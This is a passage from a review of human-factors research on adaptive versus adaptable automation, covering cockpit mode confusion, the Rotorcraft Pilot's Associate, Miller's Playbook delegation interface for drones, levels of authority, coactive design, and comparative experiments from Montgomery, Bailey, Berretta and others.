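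The timing of switches can also matter when their number is the same, as it did in the NASA experiment where some participants received another person's sequence. Oscillation is therefore a real engineering fault with known remedies, but the evidence that it causes harm is weaker than its critics assumed.

### Losing track of the mode

The evidence on mode confusion is more worrying, and it comes from working airline pilots. A machine has modes when the same control does different things at different times. For example, a knob might set the descent angle in one mode and the descent rate in another. On approach, an angle of 3.3 degrees normally means losing about 800 feet a minute. If a pilot correctly dials in 3.3 for that angle but is wrong about which mode the automation is in, the aircraft might descend at 3,300 feet a minute instead.

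Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report two studies of airline pilots and the flight management system, a computer that can guide an aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. One study examined pilots' experiences with the system in service, and the other was an experiment on how well they understood and kept track of it. Pilots became proficient at standard operations through training and regular flying. But even experienced pilots had trouble following the system's status and behaviour in some situations, and they did not fully understand how its functions fitted together. Sarter and Woods attribute these difficulties to design, including opaque interfaces, as well as to a lack of training.

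Two years later, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode*, Sarter and Woods argued that more capable and autonomous automation had created new kinds of mode error. People can tell which mode a simple machine is in by remembering the last button they pressed, but an autopilot changes mode on its own when it levels off at a chosen altitude. The pilot therefore has to monitor the automation as well as remember past inputs, and every additional mode makes this harder.

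Adaptive automation would make it harder still, because the workload estimate that triggers a change may not appear anywhere, whereas an altitude change appears on the instruments and pilots can learn what usually follows from it. Automation triggered by overload also takes over a task when the pilot has the least attention to spare for noticing. Woods had already observed, in an essay that opens the 1993 report, that the extra demands of badly adapted technology tend to come when work is fastest and most critical.

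A pilot who misses such a change may neglect a task that the automation has handed back, or work against the automation when it has taken over. Billings's list of accidents and incidents attributed to automation, which Prinzel reproduces, includes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in Japan. The crew were trying to land, but the autopilot was in the mode for abandoning a landing and raised the nose while they pushed it down.

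This crash is a warning about adaptive automation, although the autopilot itself was not adaptive. It had no measure of the crew's workload, and a pilot had triggered the mode by accident. Sarter and Woods likewise studied ordinary airliner automation. They found that skilled people lose track of modes. There are good reasons to expect system-initiated changes to make this problem worse, but these studies did not compare them with operator-initiated changes. People can also forget or misunderstand changes they made themselves, so mode confusion can occur with adaptable automation too. Both kinds need a display that makes the current mode and any recent change hard to miss.

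### A cockpit that showed its guesses

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was an attempt to keep system-initiated change while addressing some of these objections. The five-year, $80 million programme built on the Air Force's earlier Pilot's Associate and was intended for a future two-person attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the part that managed the cockpit displays. Its designers considered pilot acceptance very important, but they were willing to give up some operator autonomy in exchange for faster reactions.

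The system kept a model of the tasks that the crew might perform and updated it from events and from the crew's actions. Suppose the crew are flying towards an area they have to scout when someone fires at them with small arms, which the helicopter's sensors can't detect. The software could infer the threat from the pilot's evasive manoeuvres, radio calls and movements of the weapons. It would conclude that the crew had switched from following their route to responding to an enemy, and could then make several changes:

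- It chose which pages to put on each crew member's three main screens, such as a sensor page, a map and flight information.
- It replaced route markings on the map with symbols for threats.
- It zoomed the map in on the danger area.
- It moved pop-up windows so that they didn't cover important symbols.

If the crew then decided to attack, a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page.

All this could have been very confusing, so the designers limited how much the cockpit could change. They kept to standard display formats and did not let the software invent new layouts. When comparing possible arrangements, the software penalized those that departed from what pilots expected or made the display unstable. It calculated a new arrangement whenever the set of active tasks changed, but this only occasionally altered what the crew saw. It also responded mainly to the tasks under way and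 not to the pilot's momentary strain, so relieving the pilot would not by itself remove the reason for the change. Because Army pilots train extensively in set procedures, the software could also use fairly well-defined tasks.

The designers also showed the crew what the software had inferred. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed the current mission context and the most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. If one of these was wrong, the pilot could press the button and enter a different task. This was new in associate systems, and it let the crew correct the cause of a bad display change instead of just undoing the result. The system still did not need consent before acting, so the correction might come after the screens had changed.

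Four two-pilot crews tested the cockpit in a Boeing simulator in early 1998, after an average of nearly 25 hours of classroom and simulator training. Each crew flew shorter test scenarios and then four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They had the associate for half of the full missions and flew the rest without it, using the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment.

The pilots rated four display functions on five-point scales, and three met the programme's target of 3.5 for usefulness. On average, they reported overriding or correcting the functions between "seldom" and "now and then". The software usually detected when they meant to respond to a threat, but it sometimes inferred a response when they intended to continue past. The pilots still described its behaviour as almost always predictable. They gave the four buttons average scores between 4.0 and 4.4, where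 4 meant "of considerable use", although some complained of too little training with them. Average workload on the NASA-TLX scale was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference.

The crews could turn off any of the display functions before or during a full mission, but none of the eight pilots did. Scallen and colleagues had feared that distracted pilots would shut an adaptive system down, but that didn't happen here.

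Miller and Hannen suggest that predictability and the task display may have made pilots more tolerant of the software's mistakes. This is plausible, but they had no version without the task display for comparison. The results are also mostly the opinions of eight trained pilots, which the system's developers collected before they had finished analysing the performance data. The pilots did not rate their own performance significantly better with the associate, although they felt more effective on the main mission tasks.

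The simulation also left out task reallocation, the most contentious part of the design, because time and money ran short. Crews would have been able to authorise certain divisions of work in advance, such as letting the software send a report on the enemy with or without the copilot's approval, and the system would then have chosen among them. The version that the pilots tested inferred the crew's intentions for only one task, responding to an enemy, and even there it needed to get better at recognising when a crew had deliberately set out to attack. The favourable ratings therefore apply to a system that rearranged information automatically, and don't show that pilots would have been as comfortable with one that took over their work.

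## Delegation and the playbook: operators set the level themselves, 1999 to 2007

The task buttons in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate let a crew correct the software when it misidentified what they were doing. By 1999 Christopher Miller, who co-wrote the evaluation of that cockpit, was also working on delegation interfaces, which removed the need for the software to infer the task. The operator would state the task in as much or as little detail as they liked, and the automation would work out the rest, as a capable employee does for a manager. Raja Parasuraman, the George Mason University psychologist behind many of the adaptive automation experiments, joined Miller in developing the theory. Some of their papers call these systems "adaptive", but they are adaptable automation because only the operator changes how much the machine does.

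Combat drones were an early application. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) says that each of the drones then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people, all fully occupied with low-level control, often by joystick. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft. Nobody can steer that many by joystick at once, so the playbook approach borrows from football, where a quarterback can direct ten other players while also playing because the whole team knows the same plays.

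Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, explains the playbook analogy with the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws one of them a long pass. The name sets the goal and the general method, so a running play that gained as much ground wouldn't be a Hail Mary. The players still decide how to dodge and exactly where to run, though the quarterback can add instructions, such as who should run where. Similarly, a play in a delegation interface is a named task template that both operator and machine know. The operator can call it as it stands or add detail. Miller's group named its system Playbook.

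### Less work, less predictable results

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a trade-off between workload and unpredictability that comes from Miller and Parasuraman, who also took the machine's competence into account. Photographing a bridge with a drone requires choosing the aircraft, the route, the altitude and the moment to take the picture. Each choice the operator leaves to the machine saves work, but the operator then can't know exactly what the machine will do. So for a machine of given competence, less work for the operator means less predictable results. A more competent machine makes better choices, so the operator can safely leave it more of them, but still can't know exactly what it will choose.

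The designer of an adaptive system settles much of this trade-off in advance by choosing the trigger and what happens when it fires. A delegation interface lets operators settle it themselves, differently for each task if they wish. A pilot might order an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoitre" an area, which is quick but leaves the drone to choose its path and speed. If the path is important, the pilot can specify it, though this takes longer.

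An operator who has called a play knows that the machine has the task and has to predict only how it will fill in the details. The system also has no workload threshold to oscillate around. Mode confusion is harder to rule out, because an operator who delegated different amounts to six drones twenty minutes ago may well have forgotten which drone is doing what.

### A task model that operator and planner share

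Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, works through the case of flying a drone over a target to photograph it. The play "Overfly" breaks down into smaller tasks:

1. Achieve Airborne, which gets a drone into the air.
2. Fly to Target, which consists of one or more Fly to Waypoint tasks.
3. Photograph Target.
4. Destage, the task that follows the photograph.

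A hierarchical task model records which smaller tasks make up a larger one, their order, which are optional and where there are alternative methods. For example, the system could obtain an airborne drone by launching one or by requisitioning one that is already flying. In the ground-attack model that Miller and colleagues describe, flying in, attacking and flying out are compulsory. Suppressing the enemy's air defences is optional, but if the plan includes it, the system has to use one of three known methods.

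The operator's menus and the planning software both use this model, so each instruction means the same thing in both. If the operator selects a task that needs a destination and then clicks on a map, the software uses that point as the destination.

Operators rarely want to specify everything. A complete plan would include details such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42, and the need for that setting becomes clear only a fraction of a second beforehand. The model therefore has two lower limits. One is the finest detail a person would want to control, such as moving to a position. The other, usually finer, is the detail the flight software needs to act. Almost every plan an operator hands over is partial, so a planner has to fill in the missing details.

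While the operator is putting a plan together, the planner that Miller and colleagues built keeps checking whether the plan can still reach its goal with the available resources and time. It can also grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the planner adds the missing tasks while keeping everything the operator specified. If no plan can satisfy those instructions, it reports why, for instance that the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel. Once the operator has an acceptable plan, separate software adjusts it from moment to moment during the flight.

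The prototype was a ground-based tool for planning three types of mission. One of them, "Airfield Denial", required the operator to choose a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" or add detail, such as whether the aircraft should fly in formation. A workable plan took as few as five selections, presumably the mission type and the four points.

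### One photograph, ordered three ways

The Overfly play shows how much the operator's effort can vary. Suppose the drone must pass through six waypoints, each with a position and an altitude, on its way to a bridge. Each task the operator selects and each value the operator enters counts as one choice.

| How the operator delegates | What the operator specifies | Choices | What the planner decides |
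|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | Overfly; the bridge | 2 | Which drone, the route, the altitudes and the timing |
| Command with stipulations | Overfly; the bridge; which drone; an altitude; one point the route must pass through | 5 | The rest of the route and the timing |
| Waypoint by waypoint | Nine tasks (Achieve Airborne, six Fly to Waypoint tasks, Photograph Target, Destage); which drone; the bridge; six positions; six altitudes | 23 | Only how to carry out each step |

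Each extra waypoint adds three choices to the last method and none to the others. With ten waypoints, the operator would make 35 choices using the last method, compared with two using the single command.

The single command is fine if any sensible route will do. But if the operator knows of a gun position near the direct route that is missing from the planner's data, the command will not keep the drone away from it. The operator could add one point that takes the route around the gun and leave the other waypoints to the planner. The main attraction of delegation is that operators can specify the details they have reason to care about and leave the rest to the system.

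### Five kinds of instruction

The stipulations in the table are one of five kinds of instruction that Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, says a delegation system should support. For the bridge, they might look like this:

- **A goal:** "Get a clear photograph of the bridge by noon." The automation may use any available means.
- **A plan:** "Overfly the bridge." The automation must follow the plan, whatever the outcome.
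- **Things to avoid:** "Don't fly through the valley."
- **Things to include:** "Use Drone 2 and pass over the lake."
- **A policy:** "A sharp picture matters more than saving fuel." The automation uses this to choose between possible actions.

For the first four, the automation must report if it can't comply. The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something goes wrong. If cloud covers the bridge, a drone given the goal might wait for a gap, whereas a drone given only the plan would take the photograph anyway.

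Each rule in a policy gives a value to some state of affairs, and the software compares possible outcomes by adding up the values that apply. Suppose a sharp picture adds 5 points and returning with little fuel subtracts 2. A slow, low pass that produces a sharp picture but uses most of the fuel scores 3. A quick, high pass that produces a blurred picture but saves fuel scores 0, so the software chooses the slow one. Policies are useful when commanders must give instructions well in advance, for circumstances they can't list.

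Miller's group had built only part of this. The drone playbooks accepted plans and things to include. Letting operators also specify things to avoid would mainly have required a new interface control and a planner that followed those restrictions. Goals required changing the task model, because it listed actions and left their purposes implicit. The group put policies into separate systems, including one that divided a battlefield communications network's capacity according to a commander's priorities.

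### Tasks, authority and resources

Delegation also shows up a weakness in the usual scales of automation. Miller compares automation to an assistant who books travel. The assistant has more autonomy if the instruction is "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" than if it specifies the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The assistant also has more autonomy if they can buy the tickets without having each decision approved, or if they can spend $5,000 without asking rather than $100. Miller calls these three dimensions abstraction, authority and aggregation:

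- **Abstraction** is how broad a task the operator hands over. Overfly is more abstract than Fly to Waypoint.
- **Authority** is how far the machine may decide and act without the operator.
- **Aggregation** is how many resources the machine may use, such as one camera, one drone or a whole squad of drones.

Sheridan's ten-step scale mainly describes authority. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added four functions to it, which Miller replaces with the tasks in the hierarchy. A designer can then specify that the machine chooses where to point the sensors and reports its choice, instead of rating "information gathering" as highly automated.

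Miller also divides authority into seven grades:

1. **Full:** the machine decides how to do the task and doesn't have to report.
2. **Inform:** it decides and acts, and must report what it did, but the operator cannot override it.
3. **Override:** it reports and goes ahead unless the operator steps in.
4. **Approval:** it makes a plan but cannot act until the operator approves it.
5. **Recommend:** it suggests a plan. The operator makes the decision and chooses whether a person or the machine carries it out.
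6. **Monitor:** the operator does the planning and acting, while the machine follows along and offers criticism or improvements.
7. **None:** the operator delegates nothing.

One mission can use several grades. In Miller's example, the machine has Approval authority for getting airborne, Full authority for flying to the target, Recommend authority for the photograph and Inform authority for the final task. Resources have grades too, so the software might be allowed to use a company's own drone but need permission to use the battalion's.

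The operator can't always choose the grade of authority. If the equipment gives people no way to inspect or stop individual flight-control commands, the machine must have Full or Inform authority over them. A rule that a human must approve every weapon release limits the machine to Approval at most. Override authority can also fail in practice, because the operator may intervene too late or make the system unstable by intervening.

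These grades help distinguish adaptable automation from cautious automation. A drone with Full authority acts without asking or reporting, but the arrangement is still adaptable if only the operator can grant or revoke that authority. An operator may even prefer this arrangement for routine flying.

Miller proposed adding the authority and aggregation dimensions to Playbook. Existing versions let the operator move up and down the task hierarchy but kept authority largely constant. The planner could develop any plan within the operator's instructions, and submitted it for approval before or during execution. These versions also assumed that the automation could use any equipment it had access to.

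### Capture the flag with robots

In 2002, Miller and colleagues expected delegation to improve performance and situation awareness but had no simulation rich enough to test this. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provided the first evidence, using a game called RoboFlag. Participants used a simple form of Playbook to supervise up to eight simulated robots, which tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, participants could use automated plays, steer robots manually by setting waypoints, or do both.

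In the first experiment, the opposing team might attack or defend, and participants couldn't predict which. The delegation interface raised the rate of successful missions and shortened the time they took. Flexibility ought to help here, since a tactic that works against a defensive team may leave a flag exposed to an aggressive one.

The second experiment looked at the choice between plays and manual control. Participants performed better when they could use both as they saw fit, although they reported a slightly higher workload. Adding the option of manual control to the plays was therefore worth the extra effort, even in a fairly simple game.

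The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the instructions could be and in whether participants could assign a play to one robot or to several at once. Participants did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

That last result is a problem for delegation, because large teams are one of the main reasons to delegate. Perhaps participants with eight robots had too little time to choose between the available options, or to use manual control where it would have helped. If so, flexibility is most useful to operators who still have attention to spare. Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it many times with random variation. Its predictions of how workload would differ between interfaces closely matched what participants experienced,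 which suggests that designers could estimate these differences before building anything.

The RoboFlag research compared flexible interfaces with more restricted ones. None of the interfaces changed the level of automation on its own, so the results support giving operators options but can't show that operators choose better than an adaptive system would. Other researchers tested that comparison directly.

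Even supporters of delegation drew modest conclusions. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, call the concept "partially validated" for a relatively simple task. They warn that many promising interfaces have turned out to have problems because nobody tested them properly. They say this one might increase workload or make it uneven, and might cause long delays when operators switch between tasks.

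### The work of giving instructions

Delegation takes effort too, so it doesn't answer Rouse's objection that an operator who needs help may be too busy to arrange it. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo considered it unclear whether the gains in RoboFlag would hold under high workload and stress.

Miller's main reply is that operators can adjust how much effort they spend. An operator with no time can call a play by name, which takes two choices in the bridge example, and an operator with more time can refine it, which takes 23. A team can also develop plays long before a mission, adjust them during planning and use only their names in flight, just as a basketball team works out plays in the locker room and calls them on the court.

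This is a good answer to the complaint that instructions take too long to give, but it is less convincing about the attention that delegation needs before and after the instruction. The operator has to notice that a drone needs a new task, decide which play suits the situation and, unless they trust the planner completely, check the result. Miller notes that reviewing a plan or negotiating over it takes even longer, but gives the operator a better idea of what the machine will do. The operators who most need the two-choice command are also the least able to check what it produces. The loss of the benefit with eight robots fits this concern, though it doesn't prove that checking was the cause.

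Freedy and colleagues proposed returning some decisions to the system. Their design for supervising ground robots let the operator delegate a mission in broad terms or specify it in detail. The system would also select information according to the operator's needs, and could turn automation on or off in response to mission events and the operator's performance. Because such a comprehensive display might overload the operator, they added an on-screen assistant that would suggest the next action and draw attention to critical problems. The operator could switch the assistant off.

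This makes the design mixed initiative. It could help an operator who has failed to notice that a robot needs attention, but it brings back some of the unpredictability that delegation was meant to avoid. The 2007 paper describes the design and the planned simulation, but the experiments had not yet been done. The half of the proposal in which the assistant only makes suggestions seems safer, since the operator still decides what happens.

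### Events that no play anticipates

A playbook contains only the plays its designers thought of. The 2002 prototype had three types of mission, and a planned feature that would let operators create new ones had not yet been built. A play that worked well in training could be a poor fit for an unexpected event, and an operator in a hurry might call it anyway because its name roughly matched the situation.

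If Overfly doesn't suit the situation, the hierarchy lets the operator use its parts, such as Fly to Waypoint and Photograph Target, in another order or with other tasks. The operator can also adapt a familiar play into a new one, as when a quarterback calls a Hail Mary but plans to fake the pass and run. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, hold that a delegation system should aim for all the flexibility that a human supervisor has. In RoboFlag, participants who could combine plays with manual control did better, which gives this approach some support. But operators who build a response from small parts face the 23 choices again, probably when they have little time.

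The planner's checks help only with problems that the task model covers. The planner can report that a target is out of range because the model includes fuel. If a bridge is full of refugees and the model doesn't include them, the planner will still classify the plan as feasible.

Miller later described a more general version of this problem. Football players trying to complete a Hail Mary don't have to be told not to shoot their opponents, even though that might work, because they share a background of rules and priorities that goes far beyond the instruction. Miller calls this background the "backplane". It keeps instructions short and helps people improvise sensibly when a play breaks down. For example, a quarterback who can't make the pass may run with the ball because gaining ground is still the aim. Machines have much less of this background, and operators can easily overestimate how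 much they have.

Many drones already return to a set point by default if they lose the control signal, or warn the operator when fuel runs low, and Miller's group added play calling on top of these defaults. Miller suggests connecting plays and defaults more closely, so that the system would warn the operator before starting a play that would bring fuel down to the warning level. He writes that delegation is "not a panacea", and accepts that in any moderately complex system, instructions and built-in defaults will sometimes combine in ways the operator did not expect.

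Delegation makes such failures easier to investigate because the operator can compare what happened with an explicit instruction. They can then work out whether the machine failed to receive the instruction, interpreted a term differently or could not do the task. When an adaptive system switches itself on, there may be no instruction to compare its behaviour with. Miller later applied the same idea to transparency, arguing that an instruction helps determine what the system should report.

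### Can teamwork be divided into levels?

The objections so far grant that an operator can delegate a task, and concern whether the operator will delegate it well. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, question the underlying idea of dividing up work between people and machines. They argue that designers should begin with interdependence, meaning the ways team members rely on each other, and they call this approach coactive design. Their criticism applies to supervisory control, adaptive automation and mixed initiative because, in their view, all three rely on levels of autonomy.

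One complaint is that a level of automation describes a machine only in relation to some task, so anyone can change the level by redefining the task. The cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge, a driving competition, had to complete a course by themselves. Some could follow a road but not handle traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous at completing the course but fully autonomous at following an empty road.

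The order of the levels is also questionable. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other source of information, the computer may influence the decision more than the person does by making the final selection. Yet a computer that only finds options appears to have less autonomy than one that selects between them.

Johnson and colleagues' central point is about what the human and the computer do at the same time. At step 6 of Sheridan's scale, the computer acts unless the human stops it. This works only if the human is watching meanwhile, has enough information to judge the action and can stop it, although the scale makes it look like a property of the computer alone. Good teammates also help each other in ways that the task doesn't strictly require, for example by warning that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues call this soft interdependence,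 and have observed that it separates great teams from good ones.

They replace the level with a table of what each party needs from the other at each step. Before approving an action, the human may need to see the action, the reasons for it and the computer's confidence, and the computer needs that approval and any constraints before it starts. A designer can use the table to examine what a proposed change would do. For example, letting the computer select an action without waiting for a request would count simply as more automation on Sheridan's scale. The table shows that the human would also lose control over when the selection begins and would no longer see the alternatives.

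For the drone and the bridge, such a table might show that the operator relies on the drone to report approaching fog. The drone can finish the Overfly play without this report, so a designer who thinks only about who does which task could easily leave it out. The operator would then lose the chance to send a second drone by another route.

Miller's version of delegation avoids some of these problems because it lets the level of authority differ from task to task, instead of using a single number for the whole machine. Playbook also includes some mutual help. The planner points out problems in the operator's plan as it develops, and under Monitor authority the machine only comments on the operator's work.

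But delegation still depends on a supervisor and a subordinate. Miller acknowledges this and defends it because many human organisations work this way and many people expect to deal with complex machines this way too. The defence is strongest where one person is responsible for the result, as a drone commander is, and weaker where person and machine work on the same thing at the same time and each picks up information the other lacks.

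Johnson and colleagues support their argument with examples and a worked analysis but no experiment, so they do not show how much performance a playbook loses by treating teamwork as delegation. The two approaches can also be combined. A designer could write a table of mutual needs for each play and use it to decide what the drone should report while the play is running.

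## Experiments that compared system control with operator control

Few experiments have compared system control with operator control of the same automation. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta and colleagues, 2025), Gloria Calhoun found in a 2022 review that there were about ten papers on adaptive automation for every one on adaptable automation. Most of the direct comparisons are small, and their results conflict.

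### Automatic switching and mode errors

Montgomery carried out one of the earliest of these experiments for NASA (*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, 2001). Seventeen students ran a fictional plant, doing three tasks at once. The main task was to keep the water in two reservoirs between upper and lower limits. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and click on whichever of two bars turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges.

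Each student tried several ways of switching the automation on and off. In one, only the student could switch it, by pressing a key. In the others, the computer turned it on when the student's performance slipped, and either the student turned it off or the computer did so once performance recovered. A tone and a label on the screen announced the computer's changes.

| | Student starts and ends | Computer starts, student ends | Computer starts and ends |
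|---|---|---|---|
| Screen updates with the automation on | 18.7 | 52.9 | 30.1 |
| High gauges reset | 86% | 92.5% | 86.9% |
| Mode errors per 100 updates with the automation on | 1.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

The computer turned the automation on far more readily than the students did, and this generally helped with the gauges. It made no difference to the reservoirs, although the aid was meant to free students to attend to them.

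A mode error here meant pressing a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges. Montgomery compared mode changes started by people with those started by the system, which Sarter and Woods had not done with airline pilots. The students made far fewer errors when they did all the switching themselves. Timing may explain part of the gap, because a student already reaching for a key when the computer took over would also have been counted as making an error. Errors also carried no penalty, so students had little reason to avoid them.

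The scoring also discouraged students from using the automation. They earned 20 points for each gauge they reset themselves and nothing for those the computer reset, and Montgomery told them they could score more by keeping manual control. Students who did their own switching scored 1,714 points on average, compared with 1,367 for students who used one of the computer-started versions. When Montgomery added points for the computer's resets, the two averages were almost identical, at 1,872 and 1,869.

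### Brain waves against a button

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, compared the brain-wave trigger from NASA's Langley Research Center with a button. Students followed a moving target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons and watched for failures in an automatic system that corrected four gauges. After each 15-minute trial, they had to recall the readings on some surrounding displays. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

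In the first experiment, half of the students switched the tracking task through their own brain waves. The others received the same sequence of switches as a partner in the first group. In the second experiment, half of the students could press the space bar to get ten seconds of automatic tracking, and the others again received a partner's switches. Each experiment had usable data from 36 students.

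| How the tracking task switched | Workload, 0 to 100 | Tracking error | Fuel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the student's own brain waves | 58.6 | 29.8 | 160 |
| As for a partner in the brain-wave group | 63.3 | 28.1 | 146 |
| By the student's button | 73.5 | 33.6 | 183 |
| As for a partner in the button group | 60.5 | 27.2 | 128 |

Workload was 20 percent lower with brain-wave switching than with the button, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance or situation awareness. Bailey and colleagues conclude that students with the button had to work harder to do about as well, and suggest these students might have performed worse in longer sessions.

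The results from the other two groups suggest a more specific explanation. Students who received a partner's switches rated their workload at just over 60 in both experiments, close to the rating in the brain-wave group. Unlike in NASA's 2001 experiment, students whose own brain waves controlled the switching did not perform significantly better or report significantly lower workload than those who received a partner's switches. The only benefit was that students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation recalled the displays better when their own brain waves controlled the switching.

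The experiments are therefore better evidence about the burden of using the button than about the merits of brain waves. In the second experiment, the automation switched identically for both groups, yet the students with the button reported a higher workload and managed the fuel worse. Watching their own performance and deciding when to press apparently gave them a fourth task.

But this was a poor form of adaptable automation. The tracking task came back after ten seconds whether or not the student was ready, so the student controlled only the start of each automatic period. Bailey and colleagues chose ten seconds because it was the average in the brain-wave experiment, and they acknowledge that a longer period, or one the students set themselves, might have worked better. Most students used the automation only about 7 percent of the time.

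The students who pressed the button most often also tracked worst and reported the highest workload. Bailey and colleagues take this to mean that pressing distracted them, but struggling students would also have had more reason to press. The brain-wave and button groups also came from separate experiments, which weakens the comparison between them. Nobody assigned students at random to one or the other, and only those in the brain-wave experiment wore electrodes.

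### Noise, unmanned vehicles and a factory robot

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared adaptive and adaptable automation under noise stress. Events triggered one adaptive version, and the operator's performance triggered another. *Teaming with Technology*, which covers this experiment and a related one from 2013, reports that no version had a clear advantage in performance on the main task. Under high stress, operators with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The performance trigger sometimes left operators with more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the event trigger or operator control did.

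This is nearly the opposite of Bailey's result for workload. One possible reason is that operators worry about losing a task if they perform poorly, which distracts them. With brain-wave switching, they have no obvious standard to fall short of.

In 2012, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues considered this question for operators supervising several unmanned vehicles. According to Berretta and colleagues' summary of the paper, adaptable control can reduce complacency and improve attention, performance and confidence, but it can also add to the workload. Kidwell and colleagues therefore thought that a system that rebalanced the workload automatically might be better for the human and machine together. The trade-off is the same as in Bailey's account, except that here the extra work brings benefits.

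*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found the same disagreement. Park and colleagues (2018) found better performance and lower workload with adaptive than with adaptable automation. Sauer and colleagues (2013) found better overall system performance when the machine was in control, but lower workload, better situation awareness and more trust when the operator was. Chen and colleagues (2017) did not find that either kind of automation could maximise performance while maintaining situation awareness.

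Berretta and colleagues moved the comparison from simulators to a real robot. Their 27 participants assembled a simple gearbox, first by hand and then four times with a robot arm that held gears, placed parts and inserted screws. What changed was the robot's speed:

- In the static condition, the robot always ran at 65 percent of its maximum speed.
- In the adaptable condition, it started at 65 percent, and participants could press buttons for 30, 65 or 100 percent at any time.
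- In the adaptive condition, a camera followed the participant's head and hands. The robot ran at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres.

| | Static (10 people) | Adaptable (11) | Adaptive (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot time per gearbox | 446 seconds | 381 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Absorption in the work ("flow") | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
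| Task demands | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

All three differences in time were significant. For absorption, only the adaptive and static robots differed significantly, and for task demands, only the adaptable and static robots did. The adaptive robot was therefore clearly better than the adaptable one only on speed.

Even that result is hard to interpret, because the experimenters varied the robot's speed. The static robot could never run faster than 65 percent, and Berretta and colleagues call the comparison with it somewhat "unfair". The measured time also excluded any work participants did before the robot's first movement or after its last. The groups were very small, especially the adaptive one, and the analysis excluded four people because they had misidentified how their robot's speed was controlled.

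### Why the results differ

How well system control works depends largely on the trigger. Montgomery tested one trigger that responded only to the reservoirs and another that also took account of the gauges and the red bars. When the computer controlled both the start and the end of automation, students reset 93 percent of the high gauges with the broader trigger but only about 81 percent with the narrower one. They reset 86 percent when they did the switching themselves. Without information about the gauges, the computer apparently chose worse times to hand them back.

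Distance, which Berretta's camera measured five times a second, is much easier to measure than workload, and it was directly relevant to how fast the robot could safely move. Participants could also see what caused each change and could slow the robot by stepping closer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about triggers that have to estimate mental strain from brain waves or a falling score.

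The experiments also differed in how much effort switching took and how long each switch lasted. Suppose deciding to press a button takes two seconds of attention. That is a fifth of the ten seconds of relief from Bailey's button, but a negligible part of several minutes at a new robot speed. Berretta's participants changed the speed only about once on average. They still reported higher demands than the other groups at first, but these fell from 3.1 in the first assembly to 1.7 in the fourth, close to the other groups. Some of the extra demand of adaptable automation may therefore come from learning to use it, which a short experiment exaggerates.

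The results also depend on what is measured. In Montgomery's experiment, computer control led to better performance on the gauges, student control led to fewer mode errors, and neither had an advantage on the reservoirs. Berretta's participants worked fastest with the adaptive robot but were about equally satisfied with all three. Saghafian and colleagues report that operators generally prefer to control the level themselves, even though several studies found better performance when the system did. A designer has to judge which measures matter most in a given setting, rather than count how often each kind of automation performs better. An extra mode error is serious in a cockpit, while a worker who uses the same robot all day may care more about autonomy.

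### People misjudge how they are doing

Adaptable automation relies on operators to recognise when they need help. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, cite work by Horrey and colleagues showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. So overloaded operators may not realise they need help, and may also be too busy to ask for it, as Rouse feared. Saghafian and colleagues warn that by the time operators do realise, it may be too late.

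*Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that people choose their level of automation badly. Students had to tell short lines and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90 percent of the time. In one experiment, 36 students chose how much the machine did, from nothing to giving every answer unless they vetoed it. In another, 32 students had to use a fixed level. Some answered first and then saw the machine's answer, while others could only veto the machine's answer. The students with a fixed level generally did better than those who chose.

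The score, called d′ ("d-prime"), is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling targets from non-targets. A machine that correctly identifies 90 percent of targets and 90 percent of non-targets has a d′ of about 2.56. When students with a choice had to handle lines and tones together, they averaged 1.25 on the lines, even with the machine's help. They could have roughly doubled that score by accepting all its answers.

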